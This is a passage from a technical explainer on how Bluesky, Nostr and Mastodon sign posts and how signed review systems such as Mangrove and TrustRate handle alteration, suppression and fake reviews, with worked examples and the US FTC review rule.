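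One objection is that journalists use these signatures to authenticate leaks about powerful people, who would benefit from deniability as much as private victims do. Honest senders would also lose a way to expose a doctored copy of their own mail. Someone who timestamped the signatures before Google published the key could still prove that they were genuine, so Green's proposal would mostly work against people who steal old mail after the key is public.

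His argument is strong for email, because most people never chose to sign their messages and expected them to stay private. It is weaker for a public review that Ana signed on purpose, though she may still regret a joke or a political comment. She could leave such posts unsigned, or sign them with a separate key pair and publish the private key after a year. The second option fails if anyone timestamps the signatures before then.

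Permanent records can also conflict with the right to erasure in European data protection law. A log's operator can't remove one hash without breaking the proofs for other records. Logging only the hash keeps the text out of the log but doesn't always make the entry anonymous. Someone who knows everything in a deleted review except its star rating can hash all five possibilities and see which one is in the log.

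To prevent this, Ana can add 16 random bytes to each record before she hashes it. An outsider would then have to try up to 2^128 values for each guess at the text. If everyone deletes the record, including the random bytes, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the text. Anyone who keeps a full copy can still match it to the log. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as those for freedom of expression and legal claims, so a person named in a review can't always have it erased.

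OpenTimestamps adds random bytes automatically, and its servers do not permanently store the hashes they receive. Rekor's entries include the author's public key, so they can still connect Ana to a deleted review and show roughly when she wrote it. A timestamp authority or OpenTimestamps is safer for reviews that she may want to erase.

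## How Bluesky, Nostr and Mastodon sign posts

Bluesky, Nostr and Mastodon already sign what their users publish, so people who post there don't need a separate signing program. Each network runs on many servers, which different people can operate. The networks differ in what the signature covers and who has the private key, and these choices determine who could alter a post without anyone noticing.

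Suppose Ana posts "My kettle boils fast." on Bluesky, Nostr and Mastodon, and someone who runs a server wants to change it to "My kettle boils over."

### Bluesky signs a whole account at once

Bluesky is a network for short public posts. It uses the AT Protocol, an open set of rules that lets anyone run a server, although one company, Bluesky Social, ran most of the servers in 2024. Bluesky had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024 (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*). In March 2026, the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to standardise the protocol.

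Each Bluesky user has a repository of everything they have published and not deleted, stored on a personal data server, or host. Every post, like and follow is a separate record with its own path, which works like a file name. *Authenticated Transfer* (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026) fixes the canonical form of records by requiring all programs to encode them identically in CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. Pictures stay outside the repository, but a post's record includes their hashes. A like includes the hash of the post it refers to, so if the host changed a word in the post, the like would still point to the original version.

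The host arranges the records in a Merkle Search Tree, a Merkle tree sorted by record path, and signs only the top hash, not each record.

The software finds a record's layer in the tree by hashing its path with SHA-256, counting the zeros at the start of the binary result, halving the count and rounding down. For example, the hash of "key7" begins 000111, so it has three leading zeros and belongs in layer 1. About three quarters of all records end up in layer 0, and each higher layer has about a quarter as many as the one below. An account with 1,000 records would have about 750 in layer 0, 188 in layer 1 and 47 in layer 2. Since the layer depends only on the path, the same records always produce the same tree and the same top hash, whatever order the user published them in.

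Holmgren and Newbold illustrate this with nine records, A to I:

```
layer 2              D
layer 1     A               E         I
layer 0        B  C            F G H
```

Neighbours in a layer share a block of data called a node, unless a record from a higher layer separates them. E and I share one node, and F, G and H share another below it, between E and I. Each node also contains the hashes of the nodes directly below it.

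Suppose F is Ana's post. A reader can check it without downloading the rest of her account:

1. The reader's software hashes the post and finds the result next to path F in the bottom node.
2. It hashes the bottom node and finds the result between E and I in the middle node.
3. It hashes the middle node and finds the result to the right of D in the top node.
4. It hashes the top node and compares the result with the top hash that the host signed.

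An account with a million records would need roughly ten nodes instead of three.

The signed statement that contains the top hash is called a commit. It has six fields:

| Field | What it contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| did | The account's permanent identifier | Passing off the records as another account's |
| version | The format's version number, currently 3 | Reading the data under the wrong rules |
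| data | The top hash of the tree | Changing, adding or removing any record |
| rev | A revision code, which must increase with every commit | Presenting an old commit as the latest to someone who has seen a newer one |
| prev | The previous commit's hash, but usually nothing | Nothing, when it is empty |
| sig | The signature | Changing the other five fields |

The host encodes the first five fields as CBOR, hashes the bytes with SHA-256, and signs the digest with ECDSA. The commit doesn't include the public key, so readers have to look it up through the account's identifier. The revision code is based on the time in microseconds, but the host chooses it, so it isn't an independent timestamp.

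Because "prev" is usually empty, the commits don't form a chain like the versions of Ana's review. The repository doesn't keep earlier content either, so someone who first downloads it after an edit finds a valid signature on "boils over" and no sign that the post was edited.

*Authenticated Transfer Repository and Synchronization*, an earlier draft by Holmgren and Newbold (2026), explains why one signature covers the whole account. When an account changes keys, the host has to sign only one new commit instead of thousands of posts. Observers can also detect missing records, which they couldn't do if each post were signed separately.

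The disadvantage is that a saved post is only part of the evidence. Anyone keeping an outside copy of Ana's post also needs the tree nodes above the record, the commit and the public key in use at the time. The host replaces the commit the next time Ana likes something.

### Detecting edits and deletions on Bluesky

A reader can also use the tree to prove that a post is absent. After Ana deletes F, the host signs a new commit, and the bottom node contains only G and H. The paths are in order and F's hash fixes its layer, so F could only be before G, where the reader can see there is nothing. To prove that F was deleted, the reader also needs proof from an earlier commit that it existed.

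Hosts announce every change in a public stream. In a companion draft, also titled *Authenticated Transfer*, Holmgren and Newbold (2026) specify what each announcement contains. If the host rewords Ana's post, it has to send the new record, the new commit, the post's path and the top hash from before the change. The announcement normally gives the post's old and new hashes too. A listener's software then checks that the host has declared everything:

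1. It takes the tree nodes from the announcement and puts the post's old hash back.
2. It recalculates the top hash. If the host left another change off the list, the result differs from the earlier top hash in the announcement, and the software rejects the announcement.
3. It compares that earlier top hash with the one it saved after Ana's previous commit. If they differ, it downloads her whole repository and looks for the discrepancy.

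The listener has to store only one hash per account to notice that something has changed. To find out what changed, someone must have saved the old text, "boils fast", beforehand, because the announcements leave it out and hosts keep announcements only for a limited period. An archive or a newspaper can afford to save every post. Kleppmann and colleagues report that in July 2024, when Bluesky had six million users, a live copy of every repository fitted on one server that cost $153 a month.

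A dishonest host could still sign two different commits and send them to different listeners. The drafts describe no witnesses to catch such a split view, so listeners would have to compare commits themselves.

Most listeners use a relay, a server that combines all the hosts' streams into one, instead of connecting to every host. A relay can't reword Ana's post, because it doesn't have her signing key. It can hold back new commits or replay old ones, but a listener can check for this by comparing the revision code with the one on Ana's host.

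Ordinary readers are less well protected. Their app shows posts from an App View, a service that reads the combined stream and assembles feeds and threads. The App View normally sends posts without the tree nodes and commit needed to check them. It could therefore show "boils over" to its users, and only a reader who fetched the proof separately would find out. It can also leave the post out. Bluesky Social's App View already hides some posts legitimately, for example when one user has blocked another. Other companies can build App Views from the same data, so readers can compare what each one shows.

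Signatures don't cover the removal of a whole account either. A host or relay can mark Ana's account as suspended or taken down, and downstream servers pass the label on. The label is unsigned, and Holmgren and Newbold forbid servers to redistribute posts from an account they list as inactive. Readers would see an empty profile and have to ask Ana's host whether it had removed her account.

### Who can sign for a Bluesky user

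Bluesky's hosts normally hold their users' signing keys. Users log in with a password and can reset it by email. Kleppmann and colleagues considered leaving the keys on users' devices but decided that too many people would lose them or have them stolen.

In practice the host signs the commit, although Holmgren and Newbold describe it as signed by the account's owner. A dishonest host could therefore change "fast" to "over", sign a new commit and announce the edit. Listeners would know that the post had changed, but they couldn't tell whether Ana had requested the change. The host could also publish posts that she never wrote. The charter of the IETF working group, *Authenticated Transfer (atp)*, includes the goal of preventing falsified content and unauthorised changes. Signatures can prevent relays and strangers from passing off either as Ana's, but they can't prevent a host that has the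 key from doing so.

In the protocol overview *Authenticated Transfer*, Newbold and Holmgren (2025) expect users to have a "semi-trusting relationship" with their hosts. Users who don't want to trust a company can run their own host on a rented server or even a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

The host's power over the account also depends on who controls Ana's identity. Her permanent identifier has the form did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz. The last 24 characters encode 120 bits of the SHA-256 hash of her first identity document, which lists her host, public signing key and user name. Her user name can be her own domain, anaruiz.example. The domain and the identity document must point to each other, so readers who already know Ana's website can find her key through it.

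A central directory stores the identity documents. Each new version needs a signature from a key that the previous version authorised, so the directory's operator can't insert a false signing key. But the operator could withhold the latest version or refuse to answer. If two valid versions replaced the same old one, the operator could also choose which to show. In 2024, Kleppmann and colleagues expected a future transparency log to limit these abuses. Bluesky Social ran the directory at the time, and in September 2025 it announced plans for an independent Swiss association to take over.

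The host often also has a key that can change the identity document. Ana can add a recovery key that only she holds. The did:plc specification ranks these keys, and a higher-ranked key can cancel a change that a lower-ranked one signed within the previous 72 hours. If a hostile host replaced her keys to lock her out, Ana could reverse the change, as long as her recovery key outranked the host's key and she noticed in time.

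A recovery key can't undo signatures the host has already made in a user's name. She can move to another host and delete the forged posts there, but anyone who saved one with its proof can still show a valid signature from before the move.

Moving to another host takes three steps:

1. Ana uploads a copy of her repository and her pictures to the new host.
2. She updates her identity document, which now names the new host and a new signing key.
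3. The new host signs a fresh commit with the new key, because the latest commit must always match the current key.

She keeps her followers because their records point to her permanent identifier, not to a server. If the old host has disappeared or refuses to help, she needs her own backup and her recovery key. The old host still has the retired signing key and could sign a commit with an old revision code. Live listeners would ignore it, but someone checking an archived post would need a timestamp to rule out such a forgery.

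### On Nostr, the key is the account

Nostr is a simpler network that gives users full control of their keys. Ana doesn't register with a company. Her app generates a key pair, and the public key becomes her identity. To publish her post, called an event, the app first writes its fields in a fixed order, as JSON without extra spaces:

`[0,"<Ana's public key>",1793697300,1,[],"My kettle boils fast."]`

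The zero is the same in every post. The long number is the time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and the 1 marks a short text post. The empty brackets could contain tags, such as the identifier of a post that Ana was answering.

1. The app hashes this line with SHA-256. The digest is the event's identifier.
2. It signs the identifier with Ana's private key. The result is a 64-byte Schnorr signature, which uses the same elliptic curve as Bitcoin.
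3. It sends the fields, identifier and signature to several relays, which on Nostr are servers that store events.
4. A reader's app downloads the event from any of these relays, rebuilds the line, hashes it, and checks the identifier and signature.

If a relay's operator changes "fast" to "over", the line's hash changes. The operator can replace the identifier but cannot produce the author's signature for the new one. Nostr therefore provides by default what Ana set up by hand for her kettle review, a signed record with copies on several hosts. The reader's app still has to check the hash and signature, since an app that doesn't could display whatever a relay sends.

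Deletions are harder to detect on Nostr than on Bluesky. Relays can refuse or delete events, and they don't pass events to each other. If Ana uses five relays and one drops her post, a reader can still get it from the other four. But each event is signed separately, and no top hash covers all of Ana's posts, so if every relay the reader queries has dropped the post, the reader can't tell that it is missing. On Bluesky, the reader could at least request a signed proof that the post is absent.

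Kleppmann and colleagues point out that two people on Nostr can exchange replies only if they share a relay, so nobody can predict who will see a message. They quote Nostr's creator, who wrote that users "must embrace the inherent chaos".

Nostr's basic rules don't let users edit a short post. Ana can publish a corrected version, which is a new event with a new identifier, and ask relays to delete the old one, though they can ignore the request. Her deletion request is also a signed event, so a reader who finds it knows that she withdrew the post and that the relays didn't censor it. For longer articles, a newer version replaces the old one, and relays may keep only the latest.

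Ana's app supplies each event's timestamp, so she can backdate an event. An optional Nostr extension lets people attach an OpenTimestamps proof, which shows that the event existed by a certain date.

The drawback of this independence is that if Ana loses her key, she can't post under that identity again. If someone steals it, the thief can publish as Ana indefinitely. She can create a new key pair and announce it on her website, but her followers each have to switch from the old key. The thief can also use the old key to claim that her new account is fake. When Kleppmann and colleagues wrote in 2024, Nostr's developers were still discussing how users might replace a key.

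The suspected weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves makes this problem more pressing, because Bluesky's drafts and Nostr both rely on these curves. Once Bluesky's protocol allows a stronger signing method, a user could switch to it by changing the key in their identity document. Nostr would need to give all its users new identities, or find a trusted way to link their old keys to new ones before anyone can forge signatures from the old keys.

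### Mastodon signs the delivery

Mastodon is the best-known software in the Fediverse. Ana has an account on one server, and her followers may have accounts on many others. Mastodon's documentation describes how posts travel between them:

1. Ana's server puts her post in a message, hashes the message with SHA-256, and adds the digest to the delivery request.
2. It signs the digest, the destination and the date with a private key that it holds for Ana.
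3. A follower's server downloads Ana's public key from her server and checks the signature. It also checks that the request is less than 12 hours old.
4. It stores the post and shows it to the follower.

The signature shows that the message came from Ana's server and that nobody changed it on the way. But it is attached to the request rather than the post, so the follower receives the text without a signature to check.

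Ana's server can therefore change "fast" to "over" before it sends the message, and every signature will still be valid. The administrator of a follower's server can also change the stored copy, and people who read it there won't notice unless they look at Ana's post on another server.

If Ana's server changes the post after delivery without notifying the other servers, their copies still say "boils fast". A reader who compares the copies will see that they differ but can't prove which is the original. If the server instead sends out the new wording as an ordinary edit, Mastodon marks the post as edited, but readers can't tell whether Ana or the administrator edited it.

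In August 2026, Mastodon (2026) announced that version 4.7 encrypts users' private keys in the server's database. This reduces the damage if a backup leaks. It doesn't stop a dishonest administrator from misusing the keys, because the server needs them for every delivery.

If Ana's server shuts down without warning, other servers may still have copies of her posts, but Kleppmann and colleagues note that users can't recover their accounts. Even a planned move to another server changes her user name, and at the time of their paper, taking her posts with her required an experimental tool.

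### Attempts to sign Mastodon posts themselves

Mastodon has been able to attach signatures to posts since 2017, in the form of linked-data signatures. They travel inside the message, so another server can pass on the post together with the evidence of where it came from. Mastodon now uses them in only two situations:

- **Relays.** A Mastodon relay forwards public posts to many servers. If a post carries a signature, the receiving servers don't all have to fetch it again from the author's server.
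- **Closing a server.** A server that shuts down for good asks the others to delete its users' posts. They can no longer download its public keys, so they check these requests against keys they saved earlier.

Mastodon's documentation advises other developers not to adopt linked-data signatures. Mastodon built its version from a draft whose vocabulary changed before it was final, and W3C's largely incompatible Data Integrity standard has since replaced the whole specification. The method also depends on linked-data normalisation and its remote schemas. LibreServer's developer considered designing a simpler method without them, but thought the main difficulty would be getting enough other developers to agree on it.

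A simpler method now exists. silverpill (2022), in *FEP-8b32*, proposed adding a proof to the post itself, based on W3C's newer standard. With some fields left out, Ana's post would look like this:

```
{"type":"Note",
 "attributedTo":"https://social.example/users/ana",
 "content":"My kettle boils fast.",
 "proof":{"type":"DataIntegrityProof",
          "cryptosuite":"eddsa-jcs-2022",
          "verificationMethod":"https://social.example/users/ana#key",
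          "proofValue":"..."}}
```

To check the post, a program removes the proof, puts the rest in RFC 8785 form, the canonical form used for Ana's review, and verifies the signature with the key at the given address. The program doesn't need any remote schemas. The proof stays with the post, so a reader could save both and check them years later, as long as someone has also saved the public key. A follower's server could no longer reword the post without breaking the signature.

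The proposal is still a draft, although several smaller Fediverse projects, including Mitra and Hubzilla, have implemented it. Mastodon added support in July 2026 and released it in version 4.7, which can verify proofs on incoming posts, including those made with the post-quantum method ML-DSA-44. It checks them only if a post has no valid linked-data signature. The announcement doesn't mention adding proofs to outgoing posts, and neither does the list of changes for the first test version of Mastodon 5.0, which Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Mastodon (2026) released the final version 5.0 on 2 December.

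Developers also disagree about what a proof covers when one signed item contains another. Mastodon-style servers usually send a post inside a larger message, and both can have a proof. In a forum discussion of *FEP-8b32*, a developer of Fedify, a toolkit for building Fediverse servers, said that Fedify signs the post first and then signs the whole message, including the post's proof. Another participant read W3C's rules as requiring software to remove every proof before checking the outer signature. Under the two readings, the outer signature covers different bytes, so a server that follows one could reject an unaltered message from a server that follows the other.

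Fedify automatically checks only the outer proof, so a server that uses it could accept a message without checking the signature on the post inside. The developers have asked W3C to clarify the rule. Until it does, sending posts and messages as separate documents may be safest, but silverpill objects that some of the Fediverse's newer proposals depend on nesting posts inside messages.

Another problem is that Mastodon and BookWyrm, a Fediverse network for book reviews, use the short field name "quote" for different properties. Software could avoid the confusion by converting short names into full identifiers, but this changes the JSON, so the software can't check the signature unless it has kept the original.

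Changing how thousands of independent servers sign things is slow, even when the standard is finished. Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, July 2026* (2026) reports that Mastodon still sends an outdated type of request signature first and uses the finished standard only as a fallback, because of problems in other Fediverse software.

Even if Ana's posts carried proofs, her own server could still forge posts, because it holds her private key and publishes her public one. silverpill lists signing in the user's own app as one possible use of the proposal. If Mastodon users signed posts that way, they would have protection closer to Nostr's, along with the same risk of losing their keys.

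The table shows how the networks normally work, without a self-run Bluesky host or the proposed proofs on Mastodon posts.

| | Bluesky | Nostr | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | All the account's current records, through one top hash | One post | One delivery request |
| Who has the signing key | The author's host | The author | The author's server |
| Where copies live | On the host, relays and App Views, and with anyone who saves the stream | On the relays that the author chose | On the author's server and followers' servers |
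| Who could reword the post and still pass the checks | The host | Only someone with the author's key | The author's server, or a follower's server for its own readers |
| Can readers detect a silent edit? | Yes, if someone saved the old version, but they can't tell whether the author or the host made it | Yes, because the signature check fails | Sometimes, by comparing servers, but they can't prove which version is the original |
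| Can readers detect a silent deletion? | Yes for a single post, if someone saved an earlier proof, but the removal of a whole account leaves only an unsigned label | Only if another relay still has the post | Only if another server still has the post |
| What happens if the author loses access | The host can reset the password, and a recovery key can move the account | The author has to start again with a new key | The server can reset the password, but the account is lost if the server closes |

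## Signing reviews, and what a signature cannot fix about them

Reviews are harder to protect than posts because readers use them differently. People open Ana's website to read what she wrote, but someone buying a kettle wants to know what customers generally think of it, so they look at the average rating, skim a few reviews and forget who wrote them. Ana's signature covers only her own review. Other people wrote the rest, and the shop decides which ones to show and calculates the average. Most reviewers are also strangers to the reader, who has no reason to trust one unknown key more than another.

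The shop can therefore mislead buyers without altering any review, by leaving some out, and the kettle's maker can mislead them by adding fake ones. Existing systems for signing reviews mostly deal with the simpler problem of altered text.

### Mangrove's signed reviews

Mangrove is an open standard for signed reviews, along with a free service that stores them. The Open Reviews Association develops both, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Reviews Association*. *Here's Why We Built a Web App for Open Reviews* (carabas, 2020) introduced the web app on the technology site HackerNoon. As on Nostr, reviewers don't open an account, because a public key generated in their browser serves as their identity.

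The client library, which MapComplete publishes with its own source code, shows what a review contains:

| Field | What it contains | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| sub | An identifier for the thing under review | Yes |
| rating | A number from 0 to 100 | Yes, unless there is text |
| opinion | The text | Yes, unless there is a rating |
| iat | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | The library adds it |
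| images | Pictures | No |
| metadata | The address of the page where the reviewer wrote the review, and optional details such as a nickname | The library adds the address |

Ana's review of the kettle might look like this:

```
{"sub":"https://shop.example/kettle-2","rating":80,
 "opinion":"Boils fast. Our café has two.","iat":1793697300,
 "metadata":{"client_id":"https://mangrove.reviews/","nickname":"Ana Ruiz"}}
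```

The library turns it into a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data:

1. It writes a header that names the signing method and contains Ana's public key.
2. It encodes the header and the review as two strings of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and joins them with a dot.
3. It signs the joined string with ES256, which is ECDSA on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and adds the signature after a second dot.
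4. It sends the token to Mangrove's server.

The token preserves the exact bytes that Ana signed, so Mangrove doesn't need a canonical form. It also includes the key for checking the signature, but readers still need evidence from outside the token that the key is Ana's.

The library rejects a review with a rating of 0 and no text, because JavaScript treats 0 as a missing value. An app that used 0 as its lowest rating would lose these reviews before anyone signed them.

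Mangrove takes its identifiers from other public systems. Books have ISBNs, companies have Legal Entity Identifiers, and websites have their addresses. Places are more difficult because identifiers in OpenStreetMap, the free map that volunteers maintain, can change. Mangrove therefore uses coordinates:

`geo:47.05,8.30?u=10&q=Caf%C3%A9%20Ruiz`

This means a place called "Café Ruiz" within 10 metres of that point. For a building or park, MapComplete normally extends the radius to the farthest corner. If a new owner takes over the café and keeps the name, the old reviews stay attached to it. An earlier bug left names unencoded, so the program still searches for both encoded and unencoded names to avoid missing older reviews.

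MapComplete, a website for viewing and editing OpenStreetMap, lets people read and write Mangrove reviews on some of its maps. It automatically creates a key pair for anyone who doesn't have one. According to a comment in its code, MapComplete can load the private key from the user's OpenStreetMap preferences. If so, whoever runs OpenStreetMap's servers may be able to sign reviews as the user.

Mangrove's server sends each review twice, as a signed token and as readable fields. MapComplete displays the fields, and neither its review code nor the library checks the signature. Judging by this code, the server could change an opinion in the readable fields and MapComplete would show the changed version, though a program that checked the token would catch it.

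Anyone can download all the reviews as a spreadsheet. Its columns, as listed in a MapComplete analysis script, include the signature and public key but not the token. To verify a signature from the spreadsheet, a checker would have to reconstruct the signed bytes from separate columns, so it's easier to request the tokens from the server.

Mangrove's dataset is small. *An overview of reviews made with MapComplete* (Vander Vennet, 2023) reports 660 reviews in January 2023 and 1,059 at the end of December. Of the later total, 311 came from MapComplete and related tools, and at least 20 came from programs running on developers' own computers. In March 2024, the OpenStreetMap Wiki reported 25 to 75 new reviews a month and noted that most restaurants had none. If that rate has continued, Mangrove has roughly 2,000 to 4,000 reviews in late 2026. CoMaps, a phone map app, now displays them too, which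 may bring in more, but most people looking up a shop or restaurant would still find no reviews.

### A draft format for signed peer reviews

Academic publishers keep the records of who reviewed which paper, so reviewers can't easily take their record to another journal. Morrison (2026), in *Reviewed-By Trailer*, proposes a signed record that belongs to the reviewer. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF has not adopted Morrison's draft, and it is not a standard. A record would look like this:

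```
Reviewed-By: ~reviewer-kappa
Review-Stance: revise
Review-Of: sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
Identity-Signature: ed25519:<signature>
Identity-Key-Id: <key identifier>
```

The reviewer's stance can be accept, reject, revise, endorse or dispute. The reader's software finds the reviewer's public key through DNS, hashes the manuscript and compares the result with the digest in the record. A publisher therefore can't attach a review of version 1 to version 2. Reviewers can use a pseudonym, so the format also works for anonymous peer review.

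Under the draft's rules, however, the reviewer signs only the manuscript's digest. A publisher could change "reject" to "accept" and the signature would still be valid. The draft also allows witnesses to confirm that a review took place. They sign the same digest, so someone could present a witness's signature as a second review. These are inferences from the August version of the draft. Reviewers could prevent both tricks by signing all the fields, along with a hash of the review's text.

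Morrison bars AI models from signing as reviewers, but a person could still sign a review that a model wrote. The draft also doesn't stop a reviewer from taking a bribe, or a publisher from leaving a review out. The reviewer can notice the omission and still has the signed copy, but outsiders can't tell that a review is missing.

### Hiding reviews without breaking a signature

Suppose 100 customers sign reviews of the kettle. Sixty give it five stars and 40 give it one star, so the average is (60 × 5 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 3.4. The shop then hides 30 of the one-star reviews. The remaining 70 average (60 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 70, or about 4.4.

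| One-star reviews hidden | Reviews shown | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 70 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 5.0 |

A reader who checked all 70 signatures would find them valid, because the shop hasn't altered those reviews. On Bluesky, one signature covers all the posts in an account, so a reader can detect a missing post. No single signature covers all the kettle's reviews, because its 100 reviewers each have their own key, and only the shop has the complete set of reviews.

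An independent list of signed reviews would help people notice missing ones. Anyone who saves Mangrove's spreadsheet each month can look for signatures that have disappeared since the previous download. For the shop's reviews, customers could send signed copies to an outside index. If the index had 20 of the 30 hidden reviews, a reader could add them to the 70 on the shop's page and get an average of about 3.7. But the index can't show that the shop ever received those 20. A rival could sign 20 bad reviews, send them only to the index, and accuse the shop of hiding them. A receipt signed by the shop for each review would prove that the shop had received it.

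The shop could also publish how many reviews it has received for each star rating. Readers could then see, for example, that 40 customers gave one star but only 10 of their reviews appear. The shop could lie about the total, but numbered receipts would make this risky, because a customer with receipt 96 could disprove a claim that only 70 reviews had arrived. Mangrove's server reports a count for each subject, but the same server supplies the reviews, so the count isn't independent.

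A log of removals would provide the most detail. The shop would put each review's hash and rating in a transparency log as soon as the review arrived, and add another entry with a reason if it removed the review. In the example, the log would show that the shop removed 30 of the 40 one-star reviews and none of the 60 five-star ones. If the shop had picked 30 reviews at random, the chance that all of them had one star would be about three in 10^17.

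Even that pattern doesn't prove dishonesty. If a rival had submitted 30 fake one-star reviews, an honest shop that removed them would leave the same entries. To tell whether the removals were honest, someone independent would have to read the removed reviews, or at least a random sample of them.

Platforms also have good reasons to remove genuine customers' reviews. A review may contain threats, a shop assistant's home address, or a complaint about a different product. A public list of every review the shop received would spread material that the platform was right to remove. Logging only a hash and the reason for removal, and showing the text to an auditor in confidence, would be better. Moderation is enough work that one participant in the forum thread *A crowd-sourced review service for OpenStreetMap* suggested collecting photos and menus instead of ratings.

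Reviews can also disappear by accident. MapComplete runs two searches for reviews and removes duplicates by comparing ratings and text instead of signatures. If two customers each give a rating of 80 without a comment, and each search finds a different one of these reviews, the program keeps only one.

### The US rule on hiding reviews

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews took full effect in the United States on 21 October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) includes the full text. Under the rule, a business may not imply that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it withholds some because of their low ratings or negative content. This applies even if the business pays another company to filter them. The shop that hid 30 one-star reviews would probably break the rule if it presented the other 70 as the full set.

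The ban on suppression has limits:

- It covers reviews of products and services that the business sells. An independent review site that sells none of what it lists is outside it.
- A review counts as suppressed only if readers can't display it, so a shop can put the one-star reviews on the last page.
- The violation lies in misleading readers about the selection. A shop that clearly labels its page "selected reviews" may therefore comply.
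- A business can withhold reviews under criteria that it applies equally to praise and criticism. The FTC lists examples such as abuse, personal information, clearly false content and reviews unrelated to the products. A seller can also withhold a review that it reasonably believes is fake.

Another clause forbids using groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to get a review removed. The rule also prohibits a business from creating a review that misrepresents the reviewer's experience, which might cover a shop that turned Ana's four stars into one. But the rule doesn't require businesses to publish counts, log removals or give customers receipts, so outsiders would still struggle to find a violation.

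On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name publicly. Patterson, a lawyer at Covington, describes this as the first public enforcement action under the rule. The letters gave the companies five business days to explain how they would comply and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. They were not formal findings that any company had broken the rule.

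The published template summarises the ban on suppression, but its examples of misconduct are about fake reviews, such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, so it is unclear whether any of the ten companies had hidden criticism. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (KJK, August 2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, discusses the same ten letters and mentions no lawsuit or fine under the rule.

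### One person with many keys

The 60 five-star reviews in the example could all come from the kettle's maker. If so, the real reviews average 1.0, and the shop's 4.4 is even less accurate. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of key pairs a second, and an AI system can write 60 reviews in different styles, sign each with a new key and post them over several months. Each would have a valid signature and a genuine timestamp. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

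Blocking a bad key achieves little, because the attacker can create another. Mangrove's rating algorithm gives more weight to reviewers with a good reputation, according to HackerNoon. They earn it by posting regularly, getting other users to mark their reviews as useful, or providing evidence of a purchase. But an attacker with 60 keys can use 59 of them to mark the sixtieth's reviews as useful. Another open review site, lib.reviews, requires an invitation before anyone can write, which slows down attackers but also keeps out most honest customers.

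### Proof of purchase

A shop can make fake reviews more expensive by requiring proof of purchase. Mangrove accepts pictures of bills as evidence, but a bill may show the customer's name and address, and AI image generators can produce convincing fakes. It is safer for the shop to sign a token for each order and have the customer add it to the review. Readers can check the shop's signature, and the shop can reject a second review that uses the same token.

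An ordinary token lets the shop connect a review to an order, even if the customer writes under a pseudonym. A blind signature prevents this, because the shop signs the token without seeing it. With the toy RSA key used earlier (public key 33 and 3, private key 7), suppose the token's digest is 4:

1. Ana's software picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the power 3 to get 8. It multiplies the digest by 8 and sends the result, 32, to the shop.
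2. The shop confirms that Ana bought a kettle and signs 32. Since 32^7 leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33, the signature is also 32.
3. Ana's software removes the random number. In this arithmetic, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 32 × 17 = 544 = 33 × 16 + 16, the result is 16.

The number 16 is a valid signature on 4, although the shop saw only 32. The shop can't see what it is signing, so it needs a separate key for each product. Otherwise, someone could buy a cheap cable and review the kettle. Blind signing also offers little privacy if only two people bought the kettle that month, or if Ana signs the review with a key that readers already know is hers.

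Fake purchases are still possible. If the maker sells a $30 kettle through the shop and buys 60 of them itself, it gets back the $1,800 minus the shop's commission. At a 15% commission, the fake reviews would cost it $270 plus shipping. The shop could also issue itself free tokens.

When reviewers need a token to post, whoever issues the tokens can choose the reviewers. *pRate* (Liu and Manulis, 2019), a design for anonymous star ratings, accepts ratings only from people who have received a token from the person they are rating. This keeps out strangers, but a seller could quietly refuse tokens to customers who complain. Requiring proof of purchase also excludes people who received the product as a gift or use it at work.

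*Anonymous and Verifiable Reputation System for E Commerce Platforms Based on Blockchain* describes RepChain, a design in which several shopping platforms share one ledger of sellers' reputations. No single platform could then rewrite a seller's reputation, but the ledger couldn't stop a seller from buying its own products to review them.

### Proof of personhood and TrustRate

Proof of personhood is evidence that each key belongs to a different human being. A service might check a passport, a phone number or a scan of someone's face. These checks exclude some people, and a leak could connect pseudonymous reviewers to their real names. People can also sell or lend their verified accounts. For reviews of a kettle, proof of purchase is more useful, because a verified human may never have used the kettle. Proof of personhood makes more sense for reviews of a public park, because visitors don't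 get receipts.

*TrustRate* (Dwivedula, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2024) is a research prototype that combines limits on who can join with random selection of reviewers. It is meant to resist tampering by the company that runs a review platform, by bots, and by organised groups of paid or highly motivated people. Reviews are stored on a blockchain that users' phones maintain with the help of about 200 servers. The security analysis covers cases in which up to 25% of the phones and 80% of the servers are dishonest and work together.

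For public use, each account depends on a phone's secure hardware or an outside identity provider. For staff surveys, employees log in with their work email, and the employer approves their keys with blind signatures, so it can't tell which key belongs to whom. A review then goes through these steps:

1. Someone adds an item, such as a news article, and the system waits for a new random value that nobody could have predicted.
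2. Software hashes this value with the item's identifier and each user's public key. The 100 users with the highest hashes become the item's reviewers.
3. Each of them signs with a ring signature, which shows that one of the 100 wrote the review but not which one.
4. The review includes a tag computed as H(item, group)^k, where H is a hash function and k is the reviewer's secret key. A second review of the same item by the same person would have the same tag, so the system can reject it.

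The random selection takes away an attacker's main advantage. On an ordinary site, a few dedicated people can all review the same item, while honest users spread their time over thousands of other items. In TrustRate, someone with 10% of the accounts would get only about 10 of the 100 places on average.

Dwivedula and colleagues calculated how many accounts an attacker would need to control half the reviews on 1% of items, assuming a million users and a million new items a month:

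| Reviewers per item | Reviews per honest user each month | Accounts needed in TrustRate | Accounts needed if anyone can review anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 237,521 | 39 |
| 100 | 69 | 305,977 | 70 |
| 200 | 128 | 358,413 | 129 |

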